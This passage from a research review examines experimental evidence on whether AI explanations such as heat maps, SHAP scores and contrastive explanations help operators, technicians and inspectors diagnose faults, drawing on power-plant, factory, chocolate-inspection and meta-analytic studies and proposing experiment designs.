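No experiment has compared feature weights with contrastive explanations directly, so it is unclear whether contrastive explanations help users more. A significant result in one small study and a non-significant one in another can easily come from the same underlying effect. Contrastive explanations may help more because they include a typical range that the user can check a reading against. From a weight of 0.4 on a temperature, the user can learn that the model relied on the temperature, but not whether it is abnormal. A straightforward test would give some participants feature weights and others contrastive explanations, on the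 same trials and with more than two errors per condition.

A study of robot failures also suggests that the content of an explanation matters. *Explainable AI for System Failures* (2020) asked 45 participants to identify which of a robot's actions had failed and how to solve the problem. Some received no explanation, some received a description of only the failed action, and others received a description that also included the action's context in the robot's surroundings.

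People given either kind of explanation identified the failed action more often than people given none. Explanations with context led to significantly more correct solutions than explanations that described only the failed action. Describing only the action did not help people find a solution significantly more than giving no explanation, though it made them more confident that they had identified the action.

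A model's label differs from a usable diagnosis in a similar way. An explanation that highlights the reactor's cooling valve identifies a component, but the operator also needs to know that the valve opened because the cooling water was too warm. However, the robot explanations described the failure itself, whereas SHAP scores and heat maps describe how a model reached its output. The experiment is therefore better evidence for explaining faults to people than for explaining models to them.

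### What operators liked and what they used

Studies with working operators are more realistic than those with students, but they measure less. *XAI for Anomaly Analysis by Power Plant Operators* describes a dashboard that Dix, Koltermann and colleagues built for a 900-megawatt unit of the coal-fired plant at Boxberg in Germany. An autoencoder flags unusual periods. The dashboard then shows similar past anomalies, each sensor's contribution, a signal's actual and expected values over time, and related alarms.

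In September 2023, the researchers interviewed five operators for about 15 minutes each. The operators' experience ranged from a few months to 40 years. All five found the dashboard very helpful and gave the chart of sensor contributions the highest rating. They said it would help them decide where to send a field operator, the colleague who inspects and fixes the problem in the plant.

The top-rated chart is also one of the most likely to mislead operators. It divides the autoencoder's reconstruction error among the sensors, so it is prone to smearing. The line showing a signal's expected course can also mislead, because it is the autoencoder's reconstruction and will be wrong if a fault distorts that reconstruction. Operators can't see either problem on the screen, and interview ratings can't reveal them.

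The dashboard was meant to help operators judge whether an alarm was real, but the interviews didn't ask them to judge any. The researchers could have shown each operator a set of past alarms, some of them false, and displayed the charts for only half of the set. That would have tested whether the charts improved the operators' judgments, though five operators are too few for a firm result.

The interviews were more useful for finding practical obstacles. Operators valued the list of related alarms even though the control system already displays every alarm, because picking out the relevant ones by hand takes time. Younger field operators couldn't be expected to understand the coded sensor names, so the researchers added a decoder. Similar past cases would help mainly if somebody had recorded the repair.

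The operators were most worried about the buttons for confirming or rejecting an anomaly. They feared that some colleagues might always click "reject", and that a detector retrained on those answers would stop reporting real faults. User feedback is therefore another way for people's errors to get into a model, and explanations don't prevent this if people ignore them.

Brorsson, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing Explainability in Time Series Models*, checked whether operators could use the explanations. They visited a mine and a pulp mill in Sweden and tested 14 control-room operators with a transformer model that forecasts a key process value. Although this was not fault diagnosis, the data and users were similar.

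After showing the operators the dashboard, the researchers covered a new forecast with a piece of paper and asked the operators to predict it from the explanations. This tests forward simulation. Someone who understands why a model gives its outputs should be able to predict the next one.

Only 4 of the 13 operators counted in this test relied on the explanations. The other nine looked at the sensors they normally use and predicted where the process was heading. (The paper's counts are inconsistent, since it lists six operators from pulp production but reports on seven in this test.) The four who used the explanations had also shown a better understanding of them earlier in the session. Operators who knew less about AI had significant gaps in understanding the feature-importance display.

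In the mine, all eight operators had trouble finding the information they wanted. It took the researchers several follow-up questions to learn that the dashboard lacked sensors the operators normally consult. An explanation of a model can cover only the model's inputs, so if engineers leave out a reading that operators depend on, even a faithful explanation will seem incomplete to the operators.

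Brorsson and colleagues recognise a flaw in the test. If the model's forecast is accurate, an experienced operator can predict it by predicting the process, without understanding the model. They recommend balancing correct and incorrect forecasts, because only incorrect ones distinguish understanding the model from understanding the process. The same problem applies to fault labels, since an engineer who recognises an outer-race fault in an envelope spectrum will agree with a correct model whether or not the heat map makes sense.

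Both studies belong to the European project EXPLAIN. The project's guide, ITEA's *EXPLAIN guidebook human centered explainable AI for process industries*, says practical guidance is still lacking.

### Students, technicians and experience

Most of the controlled experiments use students because technicians are hard to recruit. The 92 participants in *Managing the unexpected* were mainly master's students in chemical engineering, with a mean age of 25. Students may need more help than technicians and so gain more from an explanation, or they may lack the knowledge to spot a bad one.

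Experience alone was a poor measure of diagnostic skill in *DiagnosticIQ* (2026), a benchmark for recommending maintenance actions. Nine people with varying familiarity with industrial equipment answered the same 40 questions and got 45.0% right on average, with individual scores from 25.0% to 67.5%. The highest scorer reported only basic familiarity, while the lowest reported some experience and named chillers as a speciality.

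Nine people are too few to show that experience makes no difference, and "some experience" is a vague category. Given the low scores, however, researchers testing explanations should measure how well participants diagnose faults without help, instead of relying on their years in the job. They also need an independent record of the true fault, because an expert's opinion may be unreliable.

What makes an explanation good also depends on how accurate the person is without the model. If a technician would be right 45% of the time alone and the model is right 80% of the time, an explanation that encourages the technician to override the model more often could lower accuracy. It helps only if the extra overrides happen mostly when the model is wrong. For a senior engineer who is right more often than the model, the danger is that a convincing explanation will lead the engineer to abandon a correct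 diagnosis.

Larger experiments with suitable participants are possible. *Neither Replacement nor Panacea* (2026) compared a chat interface with a graphical one for manufacturing decisions, measuring accuracy, completion time and workload. The researchers checked each participant's industry, seniority and decision responsibilities. Of the 313 people who started, 134 remained after the researchers removed those who were ineligible, failed attention checks or ignored the instructions. The study doesn't test explanations, but a similar one could, by keeping the interface the same and varying only whether it shows an explanation.

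### Evidence from working plants

An experimental effect would matter most if it also led to fewer breakdowns or cheaper repairs. No published study appears to have compared downtime or repair costs with and without explanations of the same model's output.

Reviews describe many explainable systems but little evidence from experiments with people diagnosing machines. *Human-in-the-Loop XAI for Predictive Maintenance* (2025) covers 63 journal articles from 2019 to early 2025 on explainable maintenance systems that involve people. It recommends designing these systems around the workflow and cognitive needs of maintenance staff. It emphasises the shortage of empirical work on generative AI, but the effect of older kinds of explanation on repairs is just as uncertain.

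When developers do report results from industrial data, they usually measure how well the detector performs, not whether the explanations help. *Explainable Predictive Maintenance* describes a study that compared detectors by the number of unplanned shutdowns they detected. The study also used SHAP to look for root causes, but this did not affect the number of shutdowns detected. In the district-heating study by Roelofs and colleagues, the early warnings also came from the detector, and the researchers did not measure whether ARCANA's sensor ranking shortened any repair.

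None of the experiments with people measured the cost of a repair, so the saving that Hughes and colleagues assumed in their cost calculation is still untested.

The German project *Explainable artificial intelligence for fault diagnosis*, funded by the national research foundation (DFG) since 2021, simulates a chocolate factory. Participants receive the model's result either alone or with an explanation, and the researchers vary the difficulty of the task and whether the model is right. They measure the time participants take, their accuracy, their eye movements and the steps they take to cross-check the model. The project planned to follow this laboratory work with a field study.

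The project covers three levels: detecting an anomaly, classifying the fault and diagnosing its cause. The explanations for the first two highlight areas in pictures of the product. For diagnosis, the explanation lists the process settings from the previous production step that the model used, which is much closer to a maintenance engineer's work.

The researchers expected explanations to make people faster when the model is right and more accurate when it is wrong. But they also expected that if a product had a second fault outside the highlighted area, people might rely too much on the explanation and miss it. Similarly, a heat map that highlights a worn bearing in a gearbox might distract a technician from a cracked gear tooth.

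The project's experiments in *The benefits and costs of explainable artificial intelligence in visual quality control* (2023) concern the visual inspection of chocolate bars for faults. *How explainable AI affects human performance* (Müller, 2024), a review by the project's co-investigator, also deals with highlighted images. The planned field study was to examine how far the experimental results apply to experts diagnosing faults in a real plant.

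A plant could run a simpler field trial with its own alarms. Software would randomly include or omit the explanation in each alarm's work order, and technicians would record whether they found the faulty part on the first visit, how long the repair took and whether the fault came back. If technicians find the faulty part on the first visit in 60% of cases without an explanation, the trial would need about 150 real faults in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 75%. The district-heating test by Roelofs and colleagues included only 55 faults, so a trial of this size would need far more machines or several years of data.

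Technicians might also learn from the explanations and apply that knowledge to alarms without them, which would hide some of the difference between the two groups. Assigning whole sites or teams at random would reduce this problem, but the trial would then need even more faults, because repairs by the same team tend to have similar results.

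## Evidence from visual inspection and from pooled studies

Researchers have collected far more data on a related task, visual inspection. Explanations that highlighted the right spot clearly helped people inspect products. Averaged over many kinds of task, however, the benefit of explanations is close to zero. The difference may depend on how easily people can check an explanation. If so, explanations of vibration data would be less likely to help, because they are harder to check.

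### Circuit boards and chest X-rays

In *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration*, 48 workers at a Siemens factory in Switzerland each inspected 200 photographs of circuit boards, 28 of which had a defect such as a missing component. A model scored each board from 0 (almost certainly defective) to 100 (almost certainly faultless). The researchers randomly assigned workers to see either the score alone or the score with a heat map of suspicious areas. Both groups also had a picture of a faultless board for comparison.

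In a second experiment, 113 radiologists looked for lung lesions in 50 chest X-rays, seven of which had at least one. The table gives average results in per cent. Balanced accuracy is the mean of the accuracies on faulty and faultless items, so approving everything would score 50%.

| Measure | Workers, score only | Workers, heat map | Model alone, boards | Radiologists, score only | Radiologists, heat map | Model alone, X-rays |
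|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 88.6 | 96.3 | 95.6 | 79.1 | 83.8 | 82.2 |
| Defects or lesions found | 82.0 | 93.0 | 92.9 | 90.4 | 90.4 | 71.4 |
| Correct predictions followed | 93.5 | 98.6 | – | 72.4 | 82.1 | – |
| Wrong predictions overruled | 86.4 | 96.9 | – | 57.7 | 50.8 | – |

The factory workers who saw only the score did worse than the model alone. Those who also saw heat maps did slightly better than the model on average, and 73.1% of them beat it. Both groups took about five seconds per board.

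Most of this gain came from workers overruling fewer correct predictions. Judging by its accuracy figures, the model was wrong about five of the 200 boards. Workers with only the score overruled about 13 of the 195 correct predictions on average, compared with about 3 for workers with heat maps. On the five wrong predictions, workers with heat maps made about half an error fewer on average. The high rate of overruling wrong predictions is weak evidence about how workers would handle other mistakes the model might make, because every worker saw the same five.

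The radiologists also gained mainly by following correct predictions. They found the same share of lesions with or without heat maps, but raised fewer false alarms with the maps. However, they also overruled fewer of the model's wrong predictions when they had the maps. That difference could be due to chance, since the model again made only five errors. Balanced accuracy alone would not have revealed it, because that measure rose.

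A plant could see a similar benefit if its technicians often reject correct diagnoses from a good model. But the factory heat maps marked where a board differed from a faultless one, so they located defects such as missing components as well as explaining the score. The closest equivalent in machine diagnosis is a ranking of the sensors that deviate most from normal, and the most abnormal sensor can be far from the failed part.

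### When the highlight is in the wrong place

The chocolate-factory experiments in *The benefits and costs of explainable artificial intelligence in visual quality control* tested what happens when an explanation marks the wrong place. In each experiment, 30 people inspected pictures of moulds holding 81 chocolate bars and had five seconds to decide whether any bar was faulty. A message first told them whether the AI had found a fault. In one block of trials, a red box also marked the supposed fault. The researchers simulated the AI to control its mistakes.

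The first experiment used six kinds of fault, some of them easy to see. The second used only fractures, the hardest kind, under uniform lighting, and had 150 trials per block instead of 90. The table gives the participants' error rates in per cent.

| Situation | Share of trials | First experiment, no boxes | First experiment, boxes | Second experiment, no boxes | Second experiment, boxes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
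| AI reports a real fault, box on the fault | 47 | 19.3 | 5.0 | 32.7 | 1.9 |
| AI reports a real fault, box on an intact bar | 10 | 17.2 | 27.4 | 29.3 | 54.1 |
| AI misses a fault, no box | 10 | 23.3 | 25.9 | 43.1 | 50.9 |
| AI correctly reports no fault, no box | 23 | 1.9 | 1.1 | 2.8 | 2.2 |
| AI reports a fault that isn't there, box on an intact bar | 10 | 7.9 | 8.1 | 9.5 | 6.7 |

The boxes changed error rates significantly only in the first two situations. In the second experiment, a correctly placed box nearly eliminated errors, while a misplaced one raised them from 29.3% to 54.1%. Anyone who believed the AI's message would have been right, so blind trust can't explain the increase.

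Eye tracking suggests a different reason. Participants in the second experiment searched the rest of the mould for 1.6 seconds when a box was misplaced, compared with 2.6 seconds when there were no boxes. They looked at the real fault in 53.6% of trials, compared with 74.9%. Many apparently checked the box, saw an intact bar and decided the AI had raised a false alarm. Participants missed the fault about as often as when the AI had missed it, so the wrong explanation cancelled the benefit of a correct warning.

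The same could easily happen in maintenance. If a monitoring system correctly detects a gearbox fault but its explanation highlights a healthy bearing, a technician who inspects the bearing and finds nothing may dismiss the alarm. Wrong highlights may also be more common in a plant than in the chocolate experiments, where about 18% of the boxes for real faults were misplaced. The best method in the water-treatment comparison by Mishra and colleagues missed over 40% of the true causes.

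The boxes still cut the overall error rate in the second experiment from 24.3% to 12.5%, because most of them were in the right place.

In the second experiment, the boxes let people dismiss the AI's false alarms about a second faster, without significantly affecting their accuracy. The researchers think this was because any visible deviation in these chocolate bars was a fault, so nothing harmless could be mistaken for one. They note that earlier studies with more ambiguous images often found that false alarms were especially damaging. Vibration spectra are more like those images because they contain many harmless peaks from gears, shafts and the electricity supply, and highlighting one of these could make a false alarm look convincing.

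These effects may differ in size among working inspectors. The participants were mostly students, and two-thirds of the moulds were faulty, a far higher share than in most real inspection work.

### The average over many tasks

Pooled results are much less encouraging. *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) combined 33 studies from 27 articles, all on classification tasks. The meta-analysis measured each effect as the difference between two groups' average accuracy divided by the standard deviation of individual scores.

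AI predictions with explanations improved accuracy over no help at all, with an effect size of 0.52. Compared with AI predictions alone, explanations added only 0.09 (95% confidence interval 0.01 to 0.16; 7,706 participants). This means that the average person with explanations does better than about 54% of people with predictions alone. By the same measure, the published test statistics imply a gain of about 1.0 for the Siemens workers and 0.5 for the radiologists.

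Even 0.09 may overstate the effect. Haag rated each study's risk of bias, based on problems such as unclear randomisation or selective reporting. The effect was 0.05 in studies at low risk, 0.11 in those with some concerns and 0.28 in those at high risk. Without the high-risk studies, the pooled effect fell to 0.07 and was no longer statistically significant.

The type of explanation made no significant difference. The effect was 0.11 for feature attribution, 0.07 for similar examples and −0.02 for counterfactuals. These averages therefore give a plant little basis for choosing between SHAP scores and similar past cases. Haag suggests that the fit between the explanation and the task matters more than the type, but could not test this with the available studies.

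The meta-analysis also provides only indirect evidence about machine diagnosis. It measured accuracy but not time, and it excluded experiments in which the same people used several displays, as in the hydraulic-system study by Rajabiyazdi and colleagues.

*Does Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?* (Alufaisan, Marusich and colleagues, 2020), an earlier experiment, found no significant benefit from explanations. Its 300 online participants predicted either whether someone had a high income or whether a defendant would reoffend. One group got no help, one got an AI prediction, and one got the prediction with a short rule explaining it. Predictions improved accuracy on the income task, but adding the rule made no significant difference on either task. Participants followed correct predictions more often than wrong ones, and the rules did not significantly change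 this. Of the 100 people who saw rules, 4 were more accurate than the AI, compared with 10 of the 100 who saw predictions alone.

With 50 people per group on each task, the experiment would almost certainly have detected a gain as large as the Siemens workers', but it could easily have missed a small one. Detecting an effect of 0.09 with 80% probability requires about 1,900 people per group, far more than any experiment on machine faults has had.

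The task in Alufaisan and colleagues' experiment resembles diagnosis from computed features, because participants saw a short list of values and a rule about some of them. The rule gave conditions under which the model would almost always make the same prediction, whatever the other values were. Participants could confirm that the conditions were met, but they couldn't tell from this whether the prediction was correct. A technician who reads that a bearing was labelled faulty because its kurtosis exceeded a threshold is in much the same position.

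### Whether the user can check the explanation

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that explanations improve decisions only to the extent that they help people verify the AI's answer, which could explain much of this pattern. Fok and Weld classified 29 earlier results by whether the explanation let people verify the answer. It did in five, and in all five, people working with the AI did better than either the people or the AI alone. The same was true of only three of the other 24, and in those three, predictions without explanations were enough. The 24 include the tasks used by Alufaisan and colleagues. However, Fok and Weld classified the explanations after the results were published, so hindsight may have influenced their choices.

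People can often check a heat map on a photograph at a glance, with little expertise, because the defect itself is visible. If the map highlights an empty socket on a circuit board, the worker can see that a component is missing and compare the socket with the faultless board. When the same researchers repeated the Siemens experiment with online participants who were not experts, heat maps raised balanced accuracy by 6.3 points, nearly as much as the 7.7 points for factory workers.

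A high score for the band around 107.5 Hz is much harder to check. The technician has to know which part that frequency belongs to, look for its multiples and rule out other sources. Even a clear peak is indirect evidence, and confirming the damage may require opening the machine. An experienced vibration analyst can do most of the checking quickly, but a general technician may have to accept the score without checking it.

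The maze experiments in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* support the hypothesis more directly, because the researchers varied how much work an explanation saved. The AI explained its choice of exit by highlighting a path, which went through a wall when the choice was wrong. Seeing the path made people accept fewer wrong answers on the largest mazes, which take much longer to solve by hand, but made little difference on small and medium ones. Explanations also reduced acceptance of wrong answers more when they were easier to check. This could help explain the weak results of Rajabiyazdi and colleagues, whose students could solve each trial without the aid.

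The hypothesis also fits the other inspection results. Lung lesions are harder to confirm than missing components, and heat maps did not help radiologists overrule the model's errors. In the chocolate experiments, a visible fault inside the box confirmed the AI's report. An intact bar there gave no information about the other 80, though participants seem to have treated it as if it did. But the inspection experiments also differed in their participants, time limits and AI accuracy, so comparing them can't show whether the hypothesis is correct.

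A direct test on machines would use the same recordings and the same model throughout, and vary only how easily people can check the explanation. The recordings would come from bearings whose condition is known from inspection, and some of the labels and highlights would be wrong. Researchers would randomly assign participants to one of four displays:

- the fault label alone;
- the label with a score for each frequency band;
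- the label and scores, plus the envelope spectrum with each part's fault frequency marked and a healthy spectrum from the same machine;
- the label and the marked spectra, without the scores.

Vibration analysts and general technicians would take part. If the hypothesis is right, the scores alone should help analysts more than technicians, and adding the marked spectra should help technicians reject wrong labels. If people do as well with the marked spectra and no scores, the benefit comes from ordinary envelope analysis, not from explaining the model.
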